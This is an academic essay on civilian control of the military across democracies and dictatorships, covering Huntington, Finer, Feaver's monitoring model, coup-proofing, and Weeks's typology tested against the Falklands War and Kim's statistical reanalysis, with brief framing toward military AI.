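# Civilian Control of the Military Across Regime Types, and Whether It Can Be Assumed for Military AI

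## What civilian control of the military means

Civilian control of the military means that civilian authorities, not officers, have the final say on policy, the use of force and senior military appointments. Every state with an army faces the same difficulty, because a force strong enough to protect the state is also strong enough to take it over. The political scientist Peter Feaver describes the task as reconciling a military that can do anything civilians ask of it with a military that does only what they authorize. *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security Practitioners* (Blankshain, 2020) treats this as the field's basic problem. A coup is the most obvious failure of civilian control, but an army can also drain the treasury, pull the country into wars it does not want, or quietly ignore civilian direction.

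Much writing on military AI assumes that civilians have solved the problem of controlling the military. Military AI is any AI that armed forces use, from decision-support systems to autonomous weapons. Decision-support systems gather information and recommend targets or actions, such as a supply plan, for a person to approve. Autonomous weapons, such as some drones, select and attack targets without further human action, so the last human decision comes earlier, when someone sets the limits of the weapon's task and activates it. Neither technology determines whether the person making these decisions answers to a civilian, or whether that civilian answers to anyone.

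### Control, oversight and constitutional control

Civilian control requires more than a constitutional provision. Blankshain cites Lindsay Cohn's summary of the conditions scholars broadly agree on. Civilians need the institutions and authority to issue orders, they must be free of undue influence while deciding what to order, and the military must obey. The second condition is the easiest to overlook. The historian Richard Kohn, whom Blankshain also quotes, lists ways American officers can get around a decision without breaking any law. They can frame the options so that only one looks reasonable, predict bad consequences, leak information, find allies in Congress, or carry out an order in a way that defeats its purpose. Kohn asks "who calls the tune in military affairs", and by that standard civilian control can be weak even in a country that has never had a coup.

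Civilian oversight is the work that ministries, legislatures, courts and auditors do to find out what the military is doing and correct it. A country can have civilian control in law without oversight, and India is the usual example. Risa Brooks, in *Civil–Military Relations in Democracy*, draws on Anit Mukherjee's study of the Indian defence establishment, where civilian bureaucrats are solidly in charge but engage little with the officers they administer, and some discount those officers' advice as parochial. Mukherjee found that this damaged procurement, promotions, operations and defence planning. Brooks holds that control is better understood as this whole process of scrutiny than as obedience, and that very few democracies have developed the process fully. Her broader usage has much to recommend it, but using separate terms for control and oversight makes it possible to say that a country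 has one and lacks the other.

Civilians can also learn a great deal about what the military has done and still lack the power to replace its leaders. After Chile returned to elected government in 1990, a presidential commission documented killings and disappearances under the dictatorship of Augusto Pinochet. Pinochet nevertheless remained commander of the army until 1998, because the constitution left over from his rule did not allow the president to dismiss him.

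Constitutional control is civilian control in which law and other institutions bind the civilians who give the orders. Joseph Stalin had firm civilian control without constitutional control. Between 1937 and early 1939 he had three of the Soviet Union's five marshals shot or beaten to death in custody, along with a large part of the high command. The army did not resist, and no court or legislature constrained him.

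Cases inside democracies are harder to classify. Rosa Brooks (2025), in *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy*, describes how President Donald Trump, in the first months of his second term, dismissed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and several other senior officers, including the services' top lawyers, then sent National Guard troops and Marines to Los Angeles to support his immigration policy. She concludes that civilians "are most assuredly controlling the military", while noting that the legality of the deployments is hotly contested. If civilian control means only that officers obey civilians, it was strong in the United States in 2025. Whether that control was also constitutional depends on what courts and Congress were able to do about the president's actions.

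Blankshain quotes the democratic principle that civilians are "still rightfully in charge" even when they know less than the officers. Under this principle, an elected government is entitled to overrule good military advice and start a foolish war, and officers who block it damage civilian control even if their judgment was better. The principle clearly covers orders that show bad judgment, but it is much less clear that it covers unlawful ones, and a definition of civilian control that mentions only obedience does not distinguish between them.

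### Huntington's bargain

The modern debate starts with Samuel Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957), which asked how a government could have an army that is both strong and obedient. Huntington's answer was professionalism. He argued that officers form a profession much as doctors do, with a specialized skill (the management of violence), a corporate identity with its own entry standards, and a responsibility to the society that depends on them. From this he derived a bargain he called objective control, in which civilians leave officers wide autonomy over tactics and operations. In return, officers stay out of politics and carry out the state's decisions, even those that go strongly against their military judgment. Huntington held that a professional officer corps will serve whichever legitimate government is in office because it has no political programme of its own.

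Subjective control, Huntington's name for the alternative, binds the military to one civilian group, such as a party, a class or a royal house. The officers obey because they share the group's interests or owe it their careers. But civilians are never a single body, and where several groups compete for power, subjective control makes the army one of the things they compete for. It can still be very durable. The communist parties of Eastern Europe indoctrinated their officers and controlled their promotions for four decades, and when those regimes fell, their armies mostly did not try to rule.

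The main objection to Huntington came from the British political scientist Samuel Finer. In *The Man on Horseback* (1962), he pointed out that the German and Japanese officer corps were among the most professional in the world and still intervened in politics. He thought professionalism could even motivate intervention, in three ways. Officers may come to see themselves as servants of the state rather than of the government of the day, and then defend the state against the government. As specialists, they may believe that only they can judge the size, recruitment and equipment of the forces. And they may refuse to act as the government's police against its domestic opponents. Latin American armies, which took on European instructors in the late nineteenth century, had a similar history. Better training led many officers to think poorly of politicians and to believe they could govern well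 themselves.

Huntington's theory becomes true by definition if a defender replies that an officer who seizes power has stopped being professional in the required sense. The theory then cannot help a government predict whether its own well-trained generals will obey.

The American evidence also poses a problem for Huntington's theory. Huntington thought the United States would need objective control to prevail in the Cold War. Feaver reexamined the period and found, as the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* recounts, that civilians habitually intruded into military business and the officer corps grew more politicized, so by Huntington's own indicators the country never adopted objective control. It still prevailed. Eliot Cohen has made a related case from wartime leaders such as Abraham Lincoln and Winston Churchill, who meddled in operations and benefited from it. But as Blankshain points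 out, Cohen chose cases that ended well, so they show that civilian meddling need not ruin an army but don't show how often it does.

The sociologist Morris Janowitz, writing in 1960, rejected a strict separation between the military and political spheres. He thought military decisions were thoroughly political and wanted civilians and officers to make them together, in an army that stayed culturally close to the society around it. But both he and Huntington ultimately relied on what officers believe about their own role.

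### Degrees of intervention

Finer also asked why armies ever obey civilians, although people in stable democracies tended to think of military obedience as natural. In 1962 alone, officers carried out successful coups in Burma, Argentina and Syria, and attempts failed in four other countries. An army is better organized than any civilian body, has an emotional prestige that ministries lack, and has the weapons. Finer answered that soldiers have two political weaknesses: they lack the skills to administer a complex society, and they lack a recognized right to rule it. Later research fits this fairly well, since military regimes have on average been shorter-lived than democracies or other kinds of dictatorship.

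Armies therefore often prefer to work on a government from behind the scenes, and Finer described four levels of military intervention. At the level of influence, officers argue their case through legitimate channels, as any department does, and civilian control is intact. At the level of blackmail, they add a threat. In March 1914, dozens of British cavalry officers at the Curragh camp in Ireland said they would rather be dismissed than move against Ulster's unionists, and the war minister gave them a written assurance, which the cabinet then disowned. At the level of displacement, the military replaces one civilian government with another. At the last level, supplantment, officers remove the civilians and run the government themselves, as Pinochet's junta did in 1973.

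The military can displace an elected government quietly, as it did in Turkey in 1997. Commanders sat beside ministers on the National Security Council, and on 28 February the generals there confronted Prime Minister Necmettin Erbakan, the leader of an Islamist party, with a list of measures against political Islam, including longer compulsory secular schooling. Tanks had driven through a town near Ankara earlier that month. Erbakan signed the measures. Over the following months, the general staff briefed judges and journalists on the Islamist danger, his coalition lost deputies, and in June he resigned. The president then asked an opposition leader to form a cabinet. Officers had brought down an elected government with a memorandum, although parliament kept sitting and no general took office. Turks call it the "post-modern coup", and a count of coups that included only those in which soldiers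 took office would omit it.

Finer argued that how far up the scale an army can go depends on the political culture around it, meaning roughly how widely people accept the procedures for transferring power and how many organized bodies (unions, churches, parties) would resist a breach of them. He put Britain and the United States in the most mature group. He put Germany from the empire to Hitler's accession and Japan between the wars one group below, because both had well-developed institutions but people disputed who held rightful authority. He offered no way to measure political culture, and there is some danger of inferring a country's political culture from its record of coups and then using it to explain that record. The scale does not depend on this explanation, though, and it is useful for describing what officers do short of taking over.

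### Feaver's model: monitoring and punishment

In a country where nobody expects a coup, the practical question is why officers obey orders they dislike. *Armed Servants* (Feaver, 2003) argues that officers decide strategically whether to obey, based on whether they expect civilians to catch and punish misbehaviour. Feaver borrowed this framework from economics, where it describes a principal who delegates work to an agent who knows more about it. *More Isn't Always Better* (Harnly, 2024) gives the example of a homeowner who hires an electrician. The homeowner cannot tell whether the wiring meets the code or whether an extra repair was necessary, and the electrician knows this.

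A government is in the same position with its army, but to a greater degree. Ministers are far from the battlefield, secrecy rules limit who can see what, and between wars ministers can judge readiness only indirectly, through exercises for example. When the services compete for a mission, each has a reason to exaggerate what it can do. Feaver says the military is "working" when it does what the civilians want in the way they want it, and "shirking" when it follows its own preferences instead. A general who puts enormous effort into a campaign the civilians don't want is therefore shirking, and so is one who deliberately delays a plan or leaks it to stop it from going ahead.

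A stripped-down version of the calculation fits on one line. The military shirks when

*gain from shirking > chance of detection × punishment*

Suppose the military gains 2, in arbitrary units, from doing things its own way and loses 10 if it is punished. If civilians have a 0.1 chance of finding out, the expected punishment is 0.1 × 10 = 1, which is less than 2, so the military shirks. If the chance of detection rises to 0.3, the expected punishment becomes 3, and the military complies even though it likes the order no better. The tipping point is a detection chance of 0.2.

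Civilians can act on each term. They can monitor more closely, with inspectors, audits and rival sources of information, and they can punish more severely. They can also reduce the gain by promoting officers who already agree with them, or by relying on a belief in subordination strong enough that defying a minister feels like a loss in itself. Huntington's professionalism enters the model here, as one influence on the gain. Monitoring takes staff and reduces officers' autonomy, which officers prize and civilians can grant as a reward for working. AI affects several of these terms because it changes both what civilians can see and how many people have to cooperate before an order takes effect.

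The one-line version assumes that detection leads to punishment. In *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, Bessner and Lorber (2012) compared two American cases in which they see little doubt about the insubordination. General Douglas MacArthur publicly defied President Harry Truman's policy in the Korean War, and Truman fired him. Colin Powell, as chairman of the Joint Chiefs, helped block President Bill Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly, but finished his term. Detection was close to certain both times, but the cases differed in whether the president was politically strong enough to act against a popular general. If civilians punish only half of what they detect, the 0.3 in the example yields an expected punishment of 1.5, and the military goes back to shirking. Where a government cannot dismiss a general at all, the punishment term may be so small that perfect information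 would make no difference.

Civilian control also depends on who the principal is. Huntington (1956), in *Civilian Control and the Constitution*, argued that the American constitution, commonly thought to guarantee civilian control, obstructed it in the twentieth century. The constitution divides authority over the forces between president and Congress, and officers can play one against the other. Later scholars generalized this argument, expecting an agent with divided principals to gain autonomy. Harnly, then an Air Force major, tested it on three disputes. The Air Force wanted to retire the A-10 attack aircraft, and the administration supported it, but Congress stopped the retirement. The Air Force also wanted to keep space operations within the service, and Congress at first agreed, but the result was a separate Space Force. The Air Force got its way while the branches disagreed only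 in the third dispute, over repealing the ban on women flying in combat. Three cases from one service cannot overturn the general claim, but they suggest that two overseers sometimes constrain an agent more than one would.

The model judges officers by whether they do what the principal wants, not by whether the order is legal. An officer who refuses an illegal order therefore counts as shirking just as much as one who sabotages a lawful order, and better monitoring and harsher punishment would suppress both. Ignoring legality may be an acceptable simplification when the government is bound by law. But when a leader wants to use troops against his own legislature, stricter enforcement makes things worse, and officers' freedom to shirk may be the last check on him.

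### Coup-proofing and what it costs

Rulers who fear removal by their own soldiers rarely rely on audits and professional ethics. They turn to coup-proofing, the measures a ruler takes to stop the armed forces from removing him. James Quinlivan set out the standard list in 1999 from Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. The rulers there

- put relatives and members of trusted ethnic or religious groups in key posts
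- built parallel armed forces, such as the Saudi National Guard, to guard the regime against the regular army
- set up several security agencies that watched the officers and one another
- encouraged technical expertise in the regular forces
- spent heavily to pay for all this and to reward loyalty.

Much of the list reads as an extreme version of Feaver's monitoring, with one addition, which is that a parallel force can shoot back.

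In *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), Erica De Bruin found that counterweights to the army made coup attempts more likely to fail, but she found little sign that they deterred officers from trying. The risk of an attempt rose in the year after a ruler created a new counterweight, presumably because the regular army saw a rival taking its money and status. A ruler who starts coup-proofing late may therefore provoke a coup. De Bruin also found a risk that such coups turn into civil wars, since there are now two armed sides.

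Coup-proofing also makes an army fight less well. In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), Caitlin Talmadge traced this to four practices: promotion by loyalty, limited training, tightly centralized command, and restrictions on the information that units may share. These practices make a plot harder to organize, but they also make it harder to coordinate tanks, artillery and aircraft, because commanders need many of the same habits to improvise together in battle as to conspire. Her most persuasive evidence is a comparison of Iraq with itself. Saddam Hussein's forces performed poorly for much of the war with Iran in the 1980s. When he feared defeat, he relaxed these practices for some units, and those units fought markedly better, though the country and the enemy were the same. Where the ruler is a civilian, coup-proofing is thus a form of civilian control that gives up part of the protection an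 army exists to provide.

Dictators accept these drawbacks because the threat from insiders is real. Milan Svolik counted how authoritarian leaders lost office in the decades after the Second World War, excluding those who left by constitutional means or died naturally. Of these 303 leaders, coups removed 205, or about two in three. Popular uprisings removed 32, public pressure for democracy 30, assassination 20, and foreign intervention 16. Svolik counts removal by any insiders from the government or its security forces as a coup, so generals did not lead all of them.

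About half of the world's governments are autocracies. The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, which classifies countries every year, counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies at the end of 2024. Of the autocracies, 35 were closed, with no multiparty elections for the executive or the legislature, and 56 held multiparty elections that were not free and fair. Of the democracies, 59 were electoral and 29 were liberal, meaning that courts and legislatures also constrain the executive. About one country in six therefore meets the standard closest to constitutional control. However, V-Dem's categories do not measure who commands the army. They also group dictators whose colleagues can dismiss them with dictators whom nobody can remove. Jessica Weeks's four types of dictatorship are based on that difference.

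## Weeks's typology: which dictatorships restrain their leaders

Jessica Weeks, an American political scientist, sorts dictatorships by whether people inside the regime can remove the leader and whether the people who matter in it are civilians or military officers. She developed the scheme in a 2012 article, *Strongmen and Straw Men*, and a 2014 book, *Dictators at War and Peace*, to explain which governments start international conflicts. She therefore focuses on whether a dictator who gambles on a war has to answer to anyone for it.

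Weeks uses "domestic audience" to mean the people who can punish or remove a leader. In a democracy, this audience is the voters. In some dictatorships it is a few dozen party officials or generals, and in others it doesn't exist. The answers to her two questions combine to give four types, whose names come from Dan Slater's work on Malaysia.

| | Civilians | Military officers |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders can remove the leader | Machine (North Vietnam, the Soviet Union under Khrushchev) | Junta (Argentina in the early 1980s) |
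| Insiders cannot reliably remove him | Boss (Iraq under Saddam Hussein, the Soviet Union under Stalin) | Strongman (Egypt under Nasser) |

In the top row, the column headings describe the audience, so a junta in Weeks's sense can have a civilian leader, provided that officers decide whether he stays. In her coding, prewar Japan was such a junta by 1937. The bottom row has no audience, so its headings describe the leader's own background. Bosses and strongmen together make up the personalist regimes.

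The Soviet Union appears twice because a country can change type while keeping the same ruling party. Stalin invaded Finland in November 1939 expecting a quick victory, and lost more than 100,000 men in a little over three months. Nobody in the Communist Party could dismiss him for it. In October 1964, the party's top committee removed Nikita Khrushchev. His colleagues' complaints included the risks he had taken over Berlin and Cuba. V-Dem's categories would put both men's governments under closed autocracy.

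*Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 7* (Reiter, Downes and colleagues, 2016) is the closest examination of the book. It contains reviews by the political scientists Alexander Downes, Hein Goemans and Alex Weisiger, and a reply from Weeks.

### Why insiders would fear a war

Weeks breaks a decision to use force into four estimates: the benefits of victory compared with staying at peace, the losses from fighting whatever the result, the losses from defeat, and the likelihood of victory. She argues that civilians, officers and personalist leaders make these estimates differently.

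Weeks thinks the officials of a ruling party are about as cautious about war as voters are. An old argument, usually credited to Immanuel Kant, holds that citizens are cautious because they bear war's burdens, which implies that party officials should be more reckless, since they can keep themselves and their sons out of the army. But most voters in a modern democracy don't fight either, and officials have other reasons for caution. An expensive war uses up money that they could hand out to supporters, and a lost war can bring down the regime on which their careers depend. Weeks also writes that these officials "do not see systematically greater gains from fighting" than voters do.

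Insiders' fear of a war restrains the leader only if they can act on it. In a machine they can, because the leader does not personally control every appointment or the secret police, and officials can share complaints without ending their careers. A leader who knows this avoids wars he isn't confident of winning. He also has to consult his colleagues, who may tell him unwelcome things. Weeks's study of North Vietnam describes extensive consultation among its leaders during the Vietnam War, and Weisiger found this account a compelling explanation of why their strategy worked. But North Vietnam was at war for most of its existence, so insiders in a machine can be very willing to fight for an aim they share.

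A junta's leader also has to worry about removal, but by fellow officers. Weeks argues that military training and experience lead officers to see the existing situation as threatening and force as an ordinary, effective way to deal with it. They are more pessimistic than civilians about diplomacy and think more about the advantage of striking first. The armed forces can also benefit from war and from the arms build-up before it. So although an audience of officers will punish a leader for losing a war, it is easier to persuade than a civilian audience that a war is necessary.

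Many people believe, contrary to Weeks, that soldiers are more reluctant than politicians to go to war because they know what it is like. Much of the evidence for this view comes from the United States. Richard Betts's *Soldiers, Statesmen, and Cold War Crises* (1977) examined the advice that officers gave presidents and found that they were generally no more eager than civilians to intervene, but favoured more force once the country was committed. The first finding counts against Weeks's view of officers, although the second fits it.

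But American officers may be a poor guide to officers who govern. *Are Soldiers Less War-Prone than Statesmen?* (Sechser 2004), the first quantitative test of the question, found that states under military government were significantly more prone to start militarized conflicts than states under civilian control. Sechser suggested that militaries without civilian oversight may lack the caution that American officers often display. Combat experience may also explain that caution. Michael Horowitz and Allan Stam (2014) compiled the backgrounds of more than 2,500 national leaders from 1875 to 2004 and found that those who had served in the military without seeing combat were the most likely to start armed conflicts.

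Weeks gives two reasons to expect aggression from personalist leaders. First, they have usually concentrated power in their own hands by defeating rivals violently, and she argues that this route favours people who are unusually ambitious and believe that force works. This should be true of civilians and officers alike, so she expects a leader's military background to make little further difference. Second, personalist leaders are rarely punished for failure. In her data, they were far more likely than leaders who face a domestic audience to stay in office after a defeat. A coalition drove Saddam Hussein's army out of Kuwait in 1991, but he ruled Iraq until foreign troops invaded twelve years later. A leader who controls everyone's career is also likely to surround himself with people who tell him he will win.

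Weeks derives four hypotheses from all this:

- Machines start no more conflicts than democracies.
- Juntas start more conflicts than machines.
- Bosses and strongmen start more conflicts than machines or democracies, and more than juntas.
- Strongmen start at most slightly more conflicts than bosses.

### Measurement and results

Weeks built her measures from data collected by another political scientist, Barbara Geddes, who had answered a long list of yes/no questions about each dictatorship to sort regimes into types of her own. Weeks used the individual answers to make two scales. The personalism scale uses eight questions, such as whether the leader personally controls the security forces and whether high office depends on his favour. The military rule scale uses five, such as whether the leader is or was a high-ranking officer and whether officers hold cabinet posts unrelated to defence.

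A regime's score on each scale is the share of questions answered yes, and Weeks sets the cutoff at 0.5. A dictatorship with six yeses out of eight on personalism and one out of five on military rule scores 0.75 and 0.2, which makes it personalist and civilian, so its leader is a boss. A regime with scores of 0.25 and 0.8 is a junta. Each answer on the personalism scale moves the score by 0.125, so a regime close to the cutoff can change type on a single judgement, such as who really controls the secret police.

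The typology leaves out many dictatorships. Weisiger counted the country-years in the book's data, each of which is one country in one year. Machines account for 627, strongmen for 584, bosses for 548 and juntas for 294. Another 1,475 belong to new or unstable regimes and 1,446 to stable authoritarian governments outside the four types, so the typology classifies only about 41% of the total. Most of the unclassified stable governments are monarchies, though the group also includes Iran after 1979. These governments are unclassified mainly because Geddes had left them out of her data. Weisiger thought that several could plausibly count as machines, since Iran's clerics can hold leaders to account and so can a royal family, as in Qatar in 1995, when the crown prince overthrew his father.

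Weeks's main test covers the years 1946 to 1999 and counts militarized interstate disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Most of these disputes end far short of war. Each observation is an ordered pair of countries in one year, which political scientists call a directed dyad-year. Argentina's behaviour toward Britain in 1982 is one observation, and Britain's behaviour toward Argentina that year is another. The statistical model is a logit, the usual choice when an outcome either happens or doesn't. In simplified form it is

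*ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁(machine) + b₂(junta) + b₃(boss) + b₄(strongman) + controls*

where p is the probability that the first country starts a dispute with the second in that year. The controls are other likely influences, such as military strength, alliances and whether the two countries are neighbours. Democracies are the comparison group. A coefficient of zero for machines would mean that, other things being equal, they start disputes exactly as often as democracies do. Raising *e* to the power of a coefficient gives an odds ratio, so a coefficient of 0.69 means that the odds are twice a democracy's.

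Weeks found that bosses and strongmen were significantly more likely to start disputes than machines or democracies, which did not differ significantly from each other. Juntas also started more disputes than machines or democracies. In data reaching back to the years between the world wars, machines were about as likely to win conflicts as democracies, and personalist regimes were significantly more likely to lose.

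Finding no difference between machines and democracies does not show that they are the same, because noisy data can hide a modest difference. The effect of having a machine-type regime is also hard to separate from that of communist ideology. By Weisiger's rough count, 387 of the 627 machine country-years belong to communist states, whose leaders might have avoided risky wars because they believed history was on their side. However, his preliminary analysis suggested that non-communist machines, such as Mexico under its long-ruling party, produced most of the result.

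The evidence on juntas is thinner, because they fought only eight wars in the war-outcome data and Japan accounts for four of them. Juntas lost three of the eight. Weeks codes Japan as losing the Pacific War and drawing its other three wars. Weisiger pointed out that counting the war with China and the 1939 border war with the Soviet Union as defeats would be just as reasonable. Juntas would then have lost five of eight, a record comparable to that of personalist regimes.

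Goemans's more basic objection was that a regime's type usually stays the same for years, so it cannot explain why that regime went to war in one year and not another. Weeks agreed that her theory compares regimes, and that explaining the timing of wars would require something that varies within a regime. Goemans also objected that splitting the data into hundreds of thousands of annual pairs of countries can make estimates look more precise than they are. Weeks replied that she needed the pairs because distance, trade and shared interests between two countries are among the best predictors of conflict.

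### Argentina in 1982

General Leopoldo Galtieri, the commander of the Argentine army, became president in December 1981 and shared power in a junta with the commanders of the navy and the air force. The navy's commander, Admiral Jorge Anaya, had backed him, according to several histories in return for action on the Falkland Islands, a British territory that Argentina claims and calls the Malvinas. On 6 January 1982, the junta decided to go ahead with an invasion. Argentine forces landed on 2 April, Britain sent a fleet to retake the islands, and the Argentine garrison surrendered on 14 June. Galtieri resigned three days later because the army's other generals would no longer support him.

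The Falklands War fits both parts of Weeks's account of juntas. The officers Galtieri answered to wanted the war, and Weeks argues that they had favoured one since before they took power. They also removed him within days of the defeat. Saddam Hussein's generals had at least as much reason to be angry in 1991, but they had no meeting where they could safely say so.

The case could also support the claim that civilians in the junta's place would have been less likely to invade, but that depends on what they would have done instead. Weeks thinks they would have taken the dispute to the United Nations, where many countries supported decolonization. They might also have held their position on South Georgia, an outlying island where the crisis had begun, and left Britain to look like the aggressor. They would have paid more attention to British domestic politics, while the junta focused mainly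 on how few forces Britain had nearby.

Weisiger was not persuaded, since the junta had sensible reasons to expect success. British officials had indicated in secret talks that they would give up the islands if the inhabitants agreed, and had complained about the inhabitants' reluctance. To retake the islands, Britain would have to land forces thousands of miles from home with no local base. A civilian cabinet might have concluded from the same facts that Britain would let the matter go. Weisiger also asked why the same military regime accepted a diplomatic process in its dispute with Chile over the Beagle Channel, which ended unfavourably for Argentina. Weeks answered that she had never called the junta irrational. Leaders with so little information can justify many different decisions, and she claims only that officers were more likely to choose force. This is a fair reply, but a single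 case can only illustrate a claim about likelihood, not confirm it.

Goemans disagreed about Galtieri's motive, arguing that he gambled on the invasion because he feared that Anaya and others would otherwise overthrow him, and that he would then suffer worse than the loss of his job. Of the 121 South American leaders who lost office between 1945 and 1982, about 38% left irregularly, for example through a coup, and 76% of those suffered exile, prison or death. Of the 60% who left regularly, only about a tenth were punished, always with exile.

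This objection applies well beyond Argentina, because it implies that an audience can push a leader into war as well as hold him back. Debs and Goemans argue more generally, in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, that a leader makes concessions for peace more readily when the outcome of a dispute has little effect on whether he stays in office, and when losing office would not be too terrible for him.

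In a simplified example, a leader who fights has an even chance of winning, and his chance of losing office is 0.1 if he wins and 0.9 if he loses, or 0.5 overall. If he concedes, his chance of losing office is 0.7, so he is more likely to stay in power by fighting. Suppose losing office does him 10 units of harm and the war does him another 3. His expected harm is then 0.5 × 10 + 3 = 8 if he fights and 0.7 × 10 = 7 if he concedes, so he concedes. If losing office means prison or death and does him 30 units of harm, the totals are 18 and 21, so he fights. If conceding carried only a 0.2 chance of losing office, he would concede in both cases. Fear of removal therefore restrains a leader who is secure in peacetime, but it can push one who is already likely to lose office toward war.

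Weeks agreed that fear of his audience, which included Anaya, helped drive Galtieri to war. But she had examined the fates of earlier Argentine junta members and leaders of similar regimes nearby, and found that those deposed by fellow officers usually escaped severe punishment. Galtieri did go to prison, but only after Argentina had returned to democracy, and for launching the war. Goemans's figures combine all South American leaders who left office irregularly, whatever their regime type, so Weeks's comparison seems closer to Galtieri's case. She also saw no sign that he thought the invasion was hopeless, as a desperate gambler might have.

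Debs and Goemans found no significant difference among types of dictatorship in how strongly a war's outcome affects the leader's survival in office. Weeks considers that difference the main reason some dictators are more careful than others. The finding does not necessarily contradict her, because Debs and Goemans divided dictators into civilians, officers and monarchs, which puts Khrushchev in the same group as Stalin. Within those groups, a difference between leaders whom insiders can remove and leaders nobody can would largely cancel out.

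Weeks and Sarah Croco later argued in *War outcomes and leader tenure* that earlier research had overlooked both whether people hold the leader responsible for entering the war and whether domestic institutions leave him open to removal. Galtieri was responsible for his war and could be removed, but a successor who inherited the same war might have stayed in power after losing it.

### Officers or borders

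Argentina had both a military government and an unsettled territorial claim, and the two often go together. Kim's *Are Military Regimes Really Belligerent?* (2016) argues that this explains why juntas look aggressive. A country with contested borders builds a large army, and the threat makes the army more united and gives it a claim to money and autonomy. Civilians hesitate to weaken it by coup-proofing because they may soon need it to fight. The army is then well placed to take power. Contested borders also cause armed disputes whoever governs, so juntas could have more disputes than other regimes even if officers were no readier than civilians to use force.

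Kim tested the first part of this argument with two measures of territorial rivalry. The first counts two countries as rivals if historical evidence shows that each country's leaders regarded the other as a threatening enemy. The second requires at least three militarized disputes between them over the same issues. Regimes in which officers rule collectively were about twice as likely to emerge in countries with a territorial rival by the first measure, and about three times as likely by the second. Rivalries over other issues had no such effect, and territorial rivalries did not make other kinds of dictatorship more likely. Kim (2019), in *External Territorial Threats and Military Regimes*, built on this finding to argue more broadly that sustained threats to a country's homeland favour military rule.

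Kim then ran a test much like Weeks's on 849,862 directed dyad-years from 1946 to 2000, using a newer classification of dictatorships by Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz. The table converts Kim's coefficients into odds ratios. A value of 2 means the odds of starting a dispute are twice a democracy's.

| Regime type | Simple model | Simple model, with territorial rivalry | Model allowing for differences between pairs | Same, with territorial rivalry |
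|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Junta | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Strongman | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Boss | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Monarchy | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The simple model roughly reproduces Weeks's results, except that bosses score well above strongmen. Juntas have odds about 46% higher than machines. When Kim controls for territorial rivalry, the gap falls to about 26%, which could easily be due to chance. The models in the last two columns allow each pair of countries its own underlying tendency toward conflict. In those models, juntas score slightly below machines even without the control for territorial rivalry, although the difference is not statistically significant.

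Kim's controls for rivalry have two problems. One of the rivalry measures counts past militarized disputes, so using it to explain disputes comes close to using conflict to explain conflict. Kim also treats rivalries as given, while acknowledging that military rulers may start them to strengthen their own position. When they do, controlling for rivalry removes part of the effect Weeks is looking for.

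Kim's comparison of different kinds of dispute avoids this problem and is better evidence against the idea that officers are generally readier to use force. Juntas started more disputes over territory than machines did, but no more disputes over anything else. If officers saw force as routine, juntas should have started more disputes of both kinds. *The Initiation of Interstate Armed Conflicts and Military Rule* also links the conflicts that military governments start to existing territorial disputes. It finds that one-man military dictatorships start more wars and armed conflicts than collective military regimes, and attributes the difference to the checks that a governing group of officers provides.

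Weeks's other distinction, between leaders whom insiders can remove and those whom they cannot, therefore holds up better than the one between civilians and officers. Brian Lai and Dan Slater (2006), in *Institutions of the Offensive*, had argued nearly the reverse, that military regimes start conflicts because they lack a ruling party to keep order and so seek support through confrontation abroad, and that limits on the leader's personal power matter little. This is hard to reconcile with Kim's results, in which civilian bosses are the most aggressive rulers in every version of the main test. Kim puts a boss's probability of starting a dispute at about three times a democracy's and six times a monarchy's.

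Kim's results are less favourable to Weeks's best-known finding. In Kim's preferred models, which allow for differences between pairs of countries, machines have odds of starting a dispute about 1.5 to 1.6 times those of democracies, a statistically significant difference. When Kim instead counts disputes per country and year, the difference between machines and democracies is again not statistically significant.

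Part of the discrepancy probably comes from the coding. Kim's machines include regimes that mix party rule with personal rule, some of which Weeks would class as boss regimes. Kim also lists Cambodia from 1975 to 2010 as a purely party-based dictatorship, though early in that period Pol Pot's forces repeatedly attacked Vietnam. On this evidence, machines are clearly less belligerent than boss regimes, but whether they are as peaceful as democracies depends on the statistical model and on which regimes count as machines.

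### Machines depend on civilian control

In Weeks's theory, civilian insiders remove the leader of a machine and officers remove the leader of a junta. Downes asked what happens when officers can remove the leader of a civilian regime. In a database of political leaders he consulted, military actors overthrew 260 of the 501 irregularly removed leaders whose manner of removal is known, or 52%. Juntas make up only about 14% of the regime-years that Weeks classifies, so many of these coups probably took place under other kinds of government.

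Party colleagues may remove a civilian leader for losing a war, and if he has to fear his army, officers may also remove him for refusing to start one. Even the Soviet Union, a standard example of a machine, was not wholly free of this problem. When a majority of the party's top committee tried to dismiss Khrushchev in June 1957, Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the defence minister, provided military aircraft to bring supporters to Moscow for a larger party meeting, which kept Khrushchev in office. Khrushchev dismissed Zhukov four months later. The episode suggests that a party leader can come to depend heavily on a general, but that in this case civilians still held final authority.

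Downes also cited the case of Egypt before its 1967 war with Israel, which Weeks codes as a strongman regime under Gamal Abdel Nasser. He followed Risa Brooks's book *Shaping Strategy* in describing Nasser as competing with his military chief, Abdel Hakim Amer. Amer blocked Nasser's attempts to control officer appointments and sent troops into the Sinai without consulting him. The intelligence agencies, which Amer controlled, spent so much effort spying on Nasser and his allies that they learned little about the Israeli forces. Nasser survived the defeat, as Weeks's theory predicts for a strongman, but he did so by purging his rivals in the army. Weeks called the case difficult and left it to specialists on Egypt.

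Weeks agreed with Downes's general point that her argument assumes civilians firmly control the military in machines, and that without this control their leaders would behave more like the leaders of juntas. She handles this by classifying a regime by its audience, so a civilian government whose survival depends on officers counts as a junta. This keeps the theory consistent, but it also means that machines have civilian control partly by definition, much as some defences of Huntington make professional officers obedient by definition. Her results are evidence about what follows when civilian insiders control both the leader and the army, but they cannot show how often civilian insiders have that control.

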